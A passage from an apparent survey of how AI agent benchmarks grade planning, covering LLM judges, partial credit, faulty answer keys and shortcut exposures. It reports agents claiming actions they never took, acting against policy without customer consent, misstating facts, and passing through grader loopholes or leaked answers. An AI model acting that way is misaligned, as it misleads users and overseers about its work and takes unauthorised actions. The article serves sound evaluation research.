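| Messages Chloe before Ben | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Moves the meeting to Saturday, notices, and corrects it before messaging anyone | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
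| Does the task but also deletes a dentist appointment | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Does the task but also reads the user's private messages | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Froger and colleagues' verifier distinguishes a run with a corrected mistake from one that was right the first time, which they consider an advantage, for example when safety matters. In a test of replanning, however, this is a drawback, because an agent that repairs a wrong change gets the same result as one that never notices the mistake.

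### A language model as the judge

On live websites, the evaluator usually can't inspect the database, and rules that check for a particular address or button stop working when the site changes. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a language-model judge for 300 tasks on 136 websites. The judge first lists the task's requirements, such as a restaurant's location and rating. It then scores each screenshot from the run for relevance and keeps the important ones. Finally, it uses the requirements, the selected screenshots and the agent's actions to decide whether the run succeeded. It agreed with human judges about 85% of the time.

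A judge that sees only the last screenshot can miss important earlier steps, and one that sees every screenshot may exceed its context limit. Xue and colleagues also left the agent's final message out of the judge's input because it often contained false claims. In the meeting task, a judge that read only "I've moved the meeting and told both guests" would pass an agent that never messaged Chloe. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of such false claims in which confident language swayed the judges. None of the judges scored above 0.65 at detecting the claims, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

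A reference solution can help a judge, as it did in Sun and colleagues' planning benchmark, as long as the judge doesn't treat it as the only correct answer. The prompt in *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) explicitly includes this condition.

### When the result is right but the procedure is wrong

Cao and colleagues measured how often agents pass τ-bench while breaking the rules or misleading the customer. They call this corrupt success: the agent reaches the correct final state through a violation of the required procedure. They check six conditions, each of which scores 1 if it holds throughout the run and 0 if it doesn't:

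- **Policy compliance** ($I_{pc}$): the agent's actions follow the rules.
- **Policy faithfulness** ($I_{pf}$): what it tells the customer about the rules is true.
- **Execution consistency** ($I_{ec}$): it did what it claims to have done.
- **Data faithfulness** ($I_{df}$): the prices, times and other facts it reports match its tool results.
- **Intent adherence** ($I_{intent}$): it respects the customer's stated wishes.
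- **Question fulfilment** ($I_{qf}$): it answers the customer's questions or explains why it can't.

If $U$ is 1 when the benchmark passes the run and 0 otherwise, the stricter score is

$$U' = U \cdot I_{pc} \cdot I_{pf} \cdot I_{ec} \cdot I_{df} \cdot I_{intent} \cdot I_{qf}.$$

Three models each attempted every τ-bench task four times. GPT-5 checked each run against the six conditions, using the policy, the expected solution and the run's full record. The table gives success rates in per cent before and after these checks.

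| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 → 58 | 60 → 44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61 → 27 | 48 → 30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68 → 16 | 40 → 9 |

Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the successes were corrupt. The checks also reversed the ranking of Kimi and Mistral in the retail domain.

In one of Kimi's runs, a customer changing a flight wanted the refund on a travel certificate. The tool rejected the certificate, so the agent used a gift card without asking, although the policy required the customer's consent. An outcome grader would count this as a successful recovery from an error because the final database was correct. The agent had also said that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m.

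The team read all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 95% of them. The rest were effects of the simulation or mistakes by the judge, such as treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as if they meant different things. But reading only flagged runs can't show how many violations the judge missed. The judge was also GPT-5, which graded its own runs as well as other models' runs.

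Corrupt success also covers more than forbidden actions. In the airline cases, policy violations made up only 24% to 35% of the errors, depending on the model. For Kimi and Mistral, more than half of the errors were false statements about the rules or the data. These can also harm a customer, but they are a different fault from taking a forbidden action, such as issuing a refund against the rules.

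### Grading the records left behind

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which takes nearly the opposite approach. While building it, the team threw out tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls. ThinkingBox's 507 business tasks come from retail, travel, insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consultancy.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The run passes only if the request appears in the booking and the support ticket is closed with the right resolution. The agent can read the ticket first, skip the customer's profile or retry a failed lookup. A program compares the final database with the expected one, and a judge model checks only whether the agent told the guest that the request depends on availability.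 The run must pass every check, and an unwanted change fails it.

ThinkingBox would catch a forbidden refund, because a refund leaves a record. But only 30 of its tasks check the agent's final response, so in most tasks an agent could give a traveller the wrong departure time and still pass. Cao and colleagues' method can catch both faults, but it relies on a judge model.

In the latest results, averaged over 20 attempts per task, the pass rates were 66.5% for Claude Opus 5, 65.4% for GPT-5.4 and 58.3% for GPT-6 Astra. A program sorted the failed runs by what went wrong. In 96.4% of Opus 5's failures, the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. Wrong updates were the main problem in only 2.0%. Li and colleagues caution that these categories describe what is visible in a run and don't establish why it failed.

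### Credit for partial progress

A pass or fail doesn't distinguish an agent that almost finished from one that achieved nothing. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) also reports the share of a task's $n$ requirements that the agent met:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if the agent met requirement $i$ and 0 if it didn't. A requirement can have prerequisites, and it counts as failed if one of them fails. In the meeting task, an agent that tells both guests about the new time but never moves the meeting would score 2/3 without prerequisites. If both messages depend on the move, it scores 0.

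Partial scores also depend on how the designers group the requirements. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) defines several measures for tasks made up of checkpoints, each with its own steps. Suppose moving the meeting is one checkpoint with one step, and informing the guests is another with two. An agent that moves the meeting and tells only Ben would score:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Full success | 0 |
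| Share of checkpoints completed | 0.50 |
| Share of all steps completed | 0.67 |
| Average share completed per checkpoint | 0.75 |

Partial credit makes sense when each part is useful on its own. If a user asks for three US states and the agent finds only Massachusetts, *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) gives it one third of the credit. Partial credit can also help locate a fault. In one ToolSandbox run, GPT-4o ran out of turns before finishing, but the milestones showed that it had turned on the services it needed.

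Partial credit is misleading when an unfinished task leaves the user worse off. Suppose a user needs a flight and a hotel for a conference, and only wants the flight if there is a room. An agent that always buys a non-refundable ticket and never finds a room would average 50%, the same as an agent that books both for half of its trips and buys nothing for the other half. But the first agent never produces a usable trip and costs every user money.

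Turning a partial score into a pass makes this worse. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) counts any ToolSandbox score above 0.55 as a success, following an earlier study. If the task had three equally weighted milestones, an agent that only forgot to tell Chloe would score 0.67 and pass.

Some benchmarks limit partial credit. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a robotics benchmark, reports progress alongside the success rate and gives the full 100 points only when the robot completes the task. *ArgGYM* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, caps the credit for some unsuccessful answers at 0.25 and gives no credit for goals already met at the start. Without that last rule, an agent could get credit for things it didn't do.

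The choice of measure can also affect which model leads. In the multi-turn tasks of *Bank-World* (2026), a Claude Opus model had the most full passes under both judges the team tried. With partial credit, it led under one judge, but a Gemini model led by 0.005 under the other. Those differences were too small to be conclusive.

### Extra steps and cost

Two agents can both succeed even if one wastes far more calls than the other. ToolMaze's recovery cost and Δτ-Bench's efficiency score measure this by comparing the agent's calls with the shortest known solution. CostBench's cost gap does the same for prices.

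The shortest plan is a demanding standard because benchmark designers know the whole environment when they write it, while the agent has to discover it. The agent that checked whether the user was free on Friday made five calls instead of four, so Δτ-Bench's formula would give it 0.8, even though it couldn't have known the check was unnecessary without making it.

*AI Agent Systems* suggests a narrower measure, the loop rate, which is the share of steps that repeat an earlier action or state. If a run has six calls and four are distinct, the loop rate is $1 - 4/6$, or about 33%. The loop rate penalises a sensible retry after a temporary tool failure, though not a search for new information.

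Low tool-call counts aren't always good, either. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, Kimi made the fewest tool calls, about seven per task, but also left out the most required actions. An agent that wastes few calls can still be slow. GPT-5 had the best score for avoiding unnecessary calls but took over two minutes per task, while Mistral took less than 30 seconds.

Measuring efficiency only on successful runs avoids rewarding agents for leaving work undone. But an agent that succeeds only on easy tasks may then look more efficient than one that also completes hard ones, so comparing them on the tasks both completed is fairer.

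## How often are the tasks and graders themselves wrong?

These graders all compare a run with something the designers wrote in advance, such as a final database, a list of milestones or a set of required changes. If the designers made a mistake, a good agent can fail or a bad one can pass. In the benchmarks researchers have audited, the share of faulty tasks ranges from about a tenth to more than half.

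### Errors in both directions

Task validity means that a task tests the right ability, and outcome validity means that the verifier grades the result correctly. A failure of either can help or hurt agents. The examples below come from the 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues that defined the two conditions (not the ToolMaze team) and from *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which lists corrections to a 2024 benchmark of office tasks.

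| Condition | Error that helps agents | Error that hurts agents |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | KernelBench asks for fast programs for graphics chips. It left the correct results in memory, where the agent's program could read them. | WorkBench asked for a task to go to the person with the fewest tasks. The search tool returned at most five results, and no tool listed the staff. |
| Outcome validity | WebArena asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The answer was 63 minutes, but a judge model accepted 45 plus 8. | WorkBench asked for a meeting to move back two hours, but also said that no meeting may end after 6 p.m. The move broke that rule, yet the grader failed agents that refused. |

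### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in July 2025 to help designers find such errors. They studied 17 agent benchmarks, most of which leading AI companies had used to present their models. They combined what they learned with faults that others had reported, advice from software testing and their own experience of building benchmarks. The checklist has three parts:

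- **Task validity** has ten checks on the tools, the environment and the set-up. For example, the benchmark should clear old data between runs and keep the answers out of the agent's reach.
- **Outcome validity** has different checks for different graders. If a grader compares final states, for instance, the answer key should include every state that a successful run could reach.
- **Reporting** has thirteen checks, such as whether the designers give margins of error and the score of a trivial agent.

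The team applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Only GAIA reported anything like a trivial agent's score.

These counts don't show how many tasks are faulty, because a benchmark was counted if it failed a single check. MLE-bench, for example, is among the seven with task-validity flaws only because its prompt doesn't give the versions of tools such as Python.

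### An agent that does nothing

Some airline customers in τ-bench ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent using GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks. The agent that returned nothing would also look perfectly consistent, since it passes the same tasks every time.

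A second trivial agent sent the customer the entire database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because when a task also requires certain information in the agent's messages, the grader only checks that it appears somewhere.

Designers can expose the empty agent, which does nothing, by pairing each forbidden request with an almost identical one that the policy allows. For example, the policy might forbid cancelling a ticket bought last week but allow cancelling the same kind of ticket bought this morning. If the benchmark gives credit only for handling both requests correctly, the empty agent scores 0, and so does an agent that cancels every ticket. An agent that flips a coin for each request still gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

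Another solution is to require a reason. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, a corrected edition of WebArena, requires the agent to report a status such as "permission denied" or "not found", where the original accepted a general "N/A". An empty reply fails because it has no status. A program can easily check the status, but an agent could still guess the right one from a short list.

The easiest fix is to publish the do-nothing agent's score next to the others, which requires no changes to the tasks. Anyone who saw its 38% beside GPT-4o's 35% would know that the overall score is a poor measure of ability. A separate score for the tasks that require a change to the database would be a better measure, because the do-nothing agent gets 0 on those.

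### Graders that accept too much or too little

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker makes the database pause and learns about its contents from the delay. The grader checked only whether the pause command appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the command somewhere it never ran. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

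A second fault was that the grader counted an attack as successful if the agent contacted a certain server directly, when the agent was supposed to make the web application contact it. The team became suspicious because agents kept passing this part in trial runs. Success rates fell by 10 points after the team blocked the direct route.

WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites, contains errors that can raise or lower scores. Some of its checks accept any answer that contains the right text, whatever else the agent adds, and its judge model accepts an empty reply when the right answer is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues estimate that these two faults raise scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

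But the same kind of evaluator also rejects successful runs. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed GPT-5.5 runs that had been marked as failures on 165 tasks selected from WebArena. In each of four set-ups, between 9 and 14 of these runs had actually succeeded, and counting them raised the score by 5.45 to 8.49 points. Often the answer was correct but in a format that the evaluator didn't accept.

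The missed successes also distorted a comparison between step limits. With one type of memory support, GPT-5.5 passed 49 tasks with a limit of 15 steps but only 43 with a limit of 25, so the extra steps seemed to make it worse. After the review, the figures were 58 and 57. Gan and colleagues reviewed only failed runs, so their corrections could only raise scores, and any false successes remained.

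### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

τ-bench was one of only three benchmarks to pass all ten task-validity checks. Zhu and colleagues gave it full marks for correct and solvable tasks because its designers had described checking them by hand. Five months later, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, went through the tasks themselves and found errors that had limited scores to about 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail.

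In one airline task, the answer key gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, and this customer wanted neither, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. In another task, the key accepts only a new booking with no checked bags, although one with three free bags would be just as valid.

The customers' instructions were also incomplete in 31 of 50 airline tasks and 53 of 115 retail tasks. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file might ask to pay with "the credit card", and the grader would accept only one of them.

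Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answer keys, completed the instructions and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. The table gives the success rates (%) of three 2025 models on the original and corrected tasks.

| Model | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 → 78.9 | 77.1 → 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 → 72.1 | 73.3 → 82.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.3 → 58.5 | 64.3 → 66.9 |

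With the corrections, GPT-5 went from last to first in airline but lost a narrow lead in retail. The three models had been within 6 points of each other in airline and were 20 points apart afterward, so the faulty tasks had hidden most of the difference between them. Some of the improvement may come from easier tasks rather than fairer grading, because the simulated customers had more complete instructions.

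Others who used the airline tasks also discarded about half of them. A Princeton leaderboard lists 24 of the 50 tasks as faulty on its page *τ-bench (airline, original)* and keeps the other 26 as a separate benchmark, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) kept 27 for a study of how agents recover from users' errors. These counts are not fully independent, because the Princeton page cites *SABER*.

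### Errors that survived the corrections

The maintainers of τ-bench have since adopted many of the corrections. *tau2 bench*, a copy of the project's page, lists more than 75 task fixes in a later edition, τ³-bench, and credits them to Cuadron and colleagues' analysis.

Yano, Hirako and colleagues (*J-tau*, 2026) translated the revised benchmark into Japanese and still found 6 invalid airline tasks out of 50 and 12 invalid retail tasks out of 114. In one airline task, the customer wanted a flight of at most three hours including layovers, but the answer key included a flight that took 7.5 hours.

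The two teams also seem to have read one of the shop's rules differently, so even a careful audit depends partly on judgement. Cuadron and colleagues corrected a retail answer because it exchanged an item for an identical one, which they say the policy forbids. Yano and colleagues changed three tasks to allow such exchanges because they found nothing in the policy against them.

Their results also show how invalid tasks hide differences between models. On the six faulty airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 5 of 18 runs and gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model, passed 6. On the repaired versions, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 14 and gpt-oss-20b passed 2. The faulty tasks were in English and the repaired ones in Japanese. The change of language can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement, because it scored about 10 points lower in Japanese on the unchanged airline tasks.

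Yano and colleagues found a more serious fault in how the software calculated averages. It treated an empty reply as a technical problem, retried up to three times, and then left the run out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, ended half of its 150 airline runs with empty replies but still scored 93.3%, the highest of eleven models and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.3%. When the team counted these runs as failures, Qwen3.5-4B's score fell to 28.7%, the lowest of the eleven.

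These revisions can change a model's score, so it is risky to compare scores from different dates. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares the October 2025 and March 2026 releases of τ²-Bench. Between the two, the maintainers changed the solutions or customer instructions for some tasks but kept the task numbers. They also changed the scoring of most retail tasks by adding a judge model that checks written statements about the conversation, although only 40 tasks have any such statements.

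### Corrections to other benchmarks

*Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a web agent, corrected 71 of WebArena's 812 tasks before using the benchmark. One answer key gave 24 orders when the right number was 21, and another expected the misspelling "canlled". *WebArena Verified*, the edition with the status codes, audited all 812 tasks and replaced the loose text matching with stricter comparisons. It also now checks the website's stored data when a task requires a change.

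Correcting a benchmark can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) compares 16 agents before and after corrections to part of BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. On average, 16.4 of an agent's answers changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. Twelve agents improved, including CHESS, which rose from 62% to 81%, and four got worse. The rankings changed considerably.

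New benchmarks have similar problems, but their designers can fix them before anyone publishes a score. For *τ-Emotion-Bench*, Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 580 customer-service tasks in which the simulated customers have emotions such as annoyance or anxiety. When the team reviewed the tasks by hand after automatic filtering, 101 (17%) still needed correction.

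### How faulty tasks limit the top score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and ten of the answer keys reject every correct run. A perfect agent then scores 90%. More generally, if a share $f$ of the keys have this fault and the agent solves a share $p$ of the other tasks, its score is

$$(1 - f) \cdot p.$$

The fault also narrows the gaps between agents. Two agents that solve 100% and 95% of the sound tasks score 90% and 85.5%.

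Many faulty tasks reject only some of the correct runs. If a customer has two cards on file and the grader accepts only one, an agent that picks one at random will pass half the time. With ten tasks like this among 100, a perfect agent averages 95%, but luck alone will typically put two perfect agents about 2 points apart, so a 2-point lead near the top of such a benchmark is weak evidence that one agent is better.

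An agent can also score above the limit. If the keys for ten of 100 tasks reject every correct run, an agent that scores 95% must have given at least five wrong answers that matched the faulty keys. It may have made the same mistakes as the designers, or it may have seen the answers before.

Six of the tasks in Yano and colleagues' English airline runs are invalid. If no run could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be 88%. With empty replies counted as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 both scored 87.3% and Qwen3.5-397B scored 86.7%. The real maximum is somewhat higher than 88%, since all three models passed some runs on the invalid tasks. The gap between 87.3% and 86.7% is one run in 150, so these scores can't show which of the three models is best.

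### Checks before release

Designers can catch many of these errors with a few checks, each of which finds different faults. The first is to run the reference solution. If it crashes or needs an item that isn't in the database, the task is broken. But a wrong solution can still run without errors, as the one with the $150 certificate does. τ-Emotion-Bench replayed its reference solutions and still had people review every task.

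A person can show that a task is possible by completing it with the same instructions and tools as the agent, and without seeing the answer key. Singh and colleagues had a person try some of the tasks that every model had failed on every attempt, and the person completed them. This is good evidence that those tasks are hard and not broken, but the tasks the person didn't try may still be broken.

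Running trivial agents exposes the opposite error, where the grader passes an agent that hasn't done the task. These agents cost almost nothing to run. Useful ones include an agent that does nothing, one that refuses every request and one that sends the user all the data it can find.

It also helps to check tasks that every model fails, especially if they seem easy. In WorkBench, agents that copied an email's text exactly failed all ten tasks that involved sending an email, because the instructions showed each line break as a backslash and the letter n, while the answer key contained real line breaks. Tasks that every agent passes are worth checking too, as the open server in CVE-Bench shows.

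Checking only suspicious results leaves the overall error rate unknown. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark for reading long documents, has this limitation because its corrections came from questions that one system answered confidently but got wrong. To estimate the overall rate, auditors need a random sample that includes tasks agents pass. If they check 100 random tasks from a large benchmark and find 10 faulty, the true share is probably between about 6% and 17%.

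## Can an agent score well without planning?

A benchmark with correct tasks and a reliable grader may still not measure planning. An agent can score well without planning if the tasks never require it to think beyond the next step, or if the test lets it reach the answer by a shortcut.

### Long tasks and tasks that need foresight

A task can take many steps and need almost no foresight. Suppose a customer asks when a refund will reach their bank, and the agent starts with a user ID. It has to find the order, the return request, the refund, the payment and finally the arrival date. If each result can be used as input to only one other tool, the agent can finish all five calls by always making the only new call available.

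Now suppose an agent has $500 to book a flight and a hotel room, and can't get a refund on either:

| Option | Price | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Flight A | $180 | Lands at 11 p.m. |
| Flight B | $240 | Lands at 3 p.m. |
| Hotel C | $220 | No check-in after 9 p.m. |
| Hotel D | $350 | None |

Flight A is cheaper, but it lands too late for Hotel C, and Hotel D would bring the total to $530. Only Flight B with Hotel C works, at $460. This task takes just two bookings, but the agent has to consider the second before it makes the first, so it should look up the hotels before paying for a flight.

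If the flights were refundable, an agent could book Flight A, discover the problem, cancel and start again. The task would then test whether it can recover from a mistake, and an agent with no foresight could still pass.

The benchmarks in earlier sections differ in how much harm a bad early choice does. In Mei Davis's τ-bench task, an agent that starts with the exchange uses up the only change allowed on the order. In PlanBench-XL, a wrong call wastes one of the agent's 100 turns, but it can't make the goal unreachable because the agent never loses the data it has already found. Mistakes in Blocksworld are also recoverable because the agent can undo every move. Planning ahead helps an agent finish PlanBench-XL and Blocksworld tasks in fewer steps, but an agent that doesn't plan ahead may still finish them.

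### Whole plans against single steps

Researchers can test whether foresight matters by varying how many steps an agent plans before it acts. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, using about 3,000 questions. Agents had to look up the answers, in databases of facts for most questions and in Wikipedia for the rest.

One question asks whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The agent has to look up Google, look up Instagram, follow the link to its parent company and compare the two numbers. The study compared two ways of doing this:

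- The **step-by-step** agent wrote one tool call, read the result and then wrote the next call.
- The **full-plan** agent wrote all the calls at once, and a program carried them out. The model rewrote the rest of the plan only if a call failed.

Both agents had the same tools, the same ten solved examples and almost identical instructions. The table shows accuracy in per cent on three of the five question sets, with the full-plan agent first and the step-by-step agent second.

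| Model | KQA Pro | GraphQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.1 / 91.2 | 70.4 / 70.2 | 60.5 / 59.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.4 / 80.6 | 53.5 / 54.0 | 57.2 / 60.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.4 / 84.8 | 62.0 / 59.4 | 51.7 / 61.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.8 / 87.0 | 74.9 / 57.7 | 54.5 / 51.9 |

The two agents scored within 4 percentage points of each other in 17 of 20 comparisons across the five sets, but the full-plan agent was much cheaper to run. The step-by-step agent read 1.3 to 4.7 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) because the model reread the instructions and tool descriptions before every call. The full-plan agent wrote more tokens with three of the four models, but the amounts were small compared with what the agents read.

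In the three exceptions, Qwen scored 10 points higher step by step than with a full plan on the HotpotQA questions, and Gemini scored 15 and 17 points lower on two of the database sets. Gemini's step-by-step agent often got stuck repeating itself. On GraphQ, it made the same call with the same arguments more than once in 35.8% of questions, while the full-plan agent never did. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write out the rest of the plan after a failure pushes the model to change its approach. Gemini's lower scores may therefore come from poor recovery and be weak evidence about its foresight.

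The comparison varies only how many calls the model commits to before it sees a result. The step-by-step agent can still think about later calls while choosing the next one, so this isn't a test of planning against no planning. The solved examples could also have given both agents the outline of a plan. Similar accuracy could therefore mean that the questions needed little foresight or that both agents had enough of it.

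Both agents did worse on questions that needed longer chains of calls, and in most settings the step-by-step agent lost no more accuracy on them than the full-plan agent did. This result fits either explanation.

The result may not extend to tasks like the flight booking, where a bad purchase can ruin the task, because a bad lookup does little harm. The full-plan agent also had a clear signal for when to replan, since a failed call returned no valid result. A tool that returned a believable but false value, as in ToolMaze's silent failures, wouldn't trigger a new plan. Otani and colleagues say that planning one step at a time may still be better for exploratory or very uncertain tasks.

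### Similar success by different routes

In March 2026, *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* compared a step-by-step agent with an agent that had a full plan on WebArena's 812 tasks, using GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model. The step-by-step agent succeeded in 38.41% of tasks and the agent with a full plan in 36.29%. The difference of about 17 tasks could easily be chance.

The two agents differed much more in how closely their steps matched a human's. The researchers completed 794 of the tasks by hand, and a judge model checked how many of the human's steps each agent had carried out. The average was 82% for the step-by-step agent and 58% for the agent with a plan. On the tasks each agent completed, the averages were 89% and 63%. An agent can evidently skip many of the human's steps and still succeed, so the share of steps it matches is a poor measure of how well it plans.

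One cause was that the agent wrote its plan after seeing only the first page. In the task about walking from MIT to Harvard and then driving to the airport, the human switched the map to walking directions. The agent's plan left out this step, perhaps on the assumption that the map would show every form of transport at once. Leaving out a step like this can make the answer wrong. The plan also included steps for noting down the travel times, which the human had no reason to record as actions, but extra steps of this kind do no harm.

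The agent with a plan still looked at each new page and chose one action at a time, with the plan in its prompt as a reminder. This comparison therefore isolates the effect of a written plan made at the start. The plan didn't raise success, and the agent took about 20 steps per task with it, compared with 15 without a plan and 8 for the human. The comparison doesn't test what happens when an agent commits to a whole sequence of actions, as the full-plan agent did in Otani and colleagues' study.

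### When writing a plan seems to help

*DeliveryBench* (Mao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulates a food courier who works in a city for two hours and tries to earn as much as possible. The agent chooses orders, picks up meals and delivers them, usually on an electric scooter. An early choice can reduce what the agent earns later. If the battery runs out, the agent has to push the scooter at a quarter of its normal speed. If the agent runs out of energy, it spends half an hour in hospital while its orders run late. It can avoid both by recharging or resting in time.

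At each step, the model normally writes a paragraph of reasoning, an action and a plan. It rereads the plan at the next step. The clock stops while the model generates its response, so planning takes up no working time. In one experiment, the model wrote only the action. The table gives the average profit per hour on one map.

| Model | With a written plan | Actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $31.7 | $19.2 |
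| GPT-5 | $27.3 | $8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | $2.3 | $2.0 |

GPT-5 lost more than two thirds of its profit and Claude more than a third. Qwen earned so little in either case that its result is almost no evidence about planning.

The experiment seems to have removed the written reasoning along with the plan, so the result is weaker evidence that planning matters than it looks. The model may have needed the reasoning just to read the map or keep track of its orders. GPT-5 also ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so it had little opportunity to make up for the loss by thinking before it answered. A cleaner test would keep the reasoning and remove only the plan that the model carries from one step to the next.

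A training experiment in the same study has the same problem. Mao and colleagues trained a small model on nine delivery sessions by a human player. When it learned from the actions alone, it lost $7.8 an hour, slightly more than before training. It copied habits such as charging the scooter without first going to a charging station. When GPT-4o added reasoning, reflections and future plans to the same actions, the trained model earned $3.2 an hour. The added text helped, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the plans from that of the reasoning and reflections.

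The human results are better evidence that planning ahead raises earnings in this task. Three people earned over $50 an hour on average, while the best model earned about $30. The people often carried several orders at once and picked up food while the scooter was charging. They scored 2.9 on the benchmark's measure of overlapping work, and no model scored above 1. Combining orders like this requires thinking about where the next few deliveries will lead, although practice with maps and games may also have helped the people.

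### Does a better plan lead to a better run?

Earlier experiments compared agents with and without a plan. Sun and colleagues also varied the quality of the plan. They compared runs that had no written plan with runs that followed either a first draft of a plan or its revision, using the 200 τ²-Bench tasks described earlier and 200 tasks from ToolSandbox.

The ToolSandbox milestone scores are out of 100, and the τ²-Bench rewards run from 0 to 1.

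| Benchmark | Model | No written plan | First draft | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| τ²-Bench | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| τ²-Bench | Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| τ²-Bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Comparing the first two columns isolates the effect of writing a plan before starting. The plan made little difference in most cases, though it raised Qwen's score on τ²-Bench by 0.11. An agent without a written plan can still work out its next steps as it goes, so a small difference doesn't mean planning is useless.

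The last two columns show the effect of the revision alone, because both runs began with the same draft and used the same scaffold. Every model did better with the revised plan, which suggests that a plan's content affects how well the agent performs. But the critic had seen information about the correct solution, so the gain reflects outside help as well as better planning.

In another experiment, six open-weight models checked their own answers against a list of six common types of error, without seeing a solution. This review raised their accuracy on whole plans by 13 to 29 percentage points. On next-step questions, it left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered that of the other five by up to 17 points, because the models sometimes replaced a good action with a worse one.

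Without the list of errors, no model gained more than 7 points on whole plans, and one got worse. The judge used the same six types of error to mark the answers, so the list also gave the models the judge's criteria. Nobody executed these plans, so the experiment doesn't show whether the corrected ones would have succeeded more often.

None of these experiments can switch off planning inside a model. Even a model that writes only a single action may have considered later steps when choosing it. Removing the written plan shows how much writing a plan helps. To find out whether a task needs foresight, researchers have to examine the task itself and how well a simple program without foresight does on it.

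### When the test exposes a shortcut

An agent can also score well by avoiding the problem. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (July 2026), Shao, Chen and colleagues call a benchmark's protocol valid if an agent can succeed only by using the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The protocol covers everything from the files and tools the agent can access to how the grader awards the score.

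They look for three things in a run:

1. **Exposure:** the test makes a shortcut available.
2. **Use:** the agent takes the shortcut.
3. **Misleading credit:** the grader gives the agent a higher score than its ability justifies.

Suppose the designers of the flight task create an exposure by accidentally leaving the correct booking in the customer's notes. An agent that reads the notes and copies the booking has used the shortcut, so it gets misleading credit if it passes. But a pass is still good evidence of planning if the agent never opens the notes and works out the right combination itself.

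An agent can get misleading credit without looking for a shortcut. One agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks with empty responses because the grader gave credit for doing nothing.

An agent can score well without planning and without breaking any rules. Searching the web, reading a file and saving a result for later are normal parts of an agent's work, but they become a problem when they replace the ability being tested. For example, looking up a published answer may be exactly the right behaviour in a benchmark that tests whether an agent can find information, but it makes the score misleading if the benchmark is meant to test whether the agent can work out the answer itself.

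Shao and colleagues sort exposures into five types, each with its own remedy:

| Type | What the agent can take advantage of | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer source | A published solution | Remove clues to where the task came from, and keep the solution private |
| Hidden state | Files or settings that should be out of reach | Store them separately from the agent's workspace |
| Generation mechanism | A pattern in how the designers produced the tasks | Hide or vary the pattern |
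| Interaction feedback | Scores or error messages that reveal the answer | Limit what the feedback reveals |
| Evaluation pipeline | A fault in the grader | Check what the agent submits, reset the system between runs and try to fool the grader |

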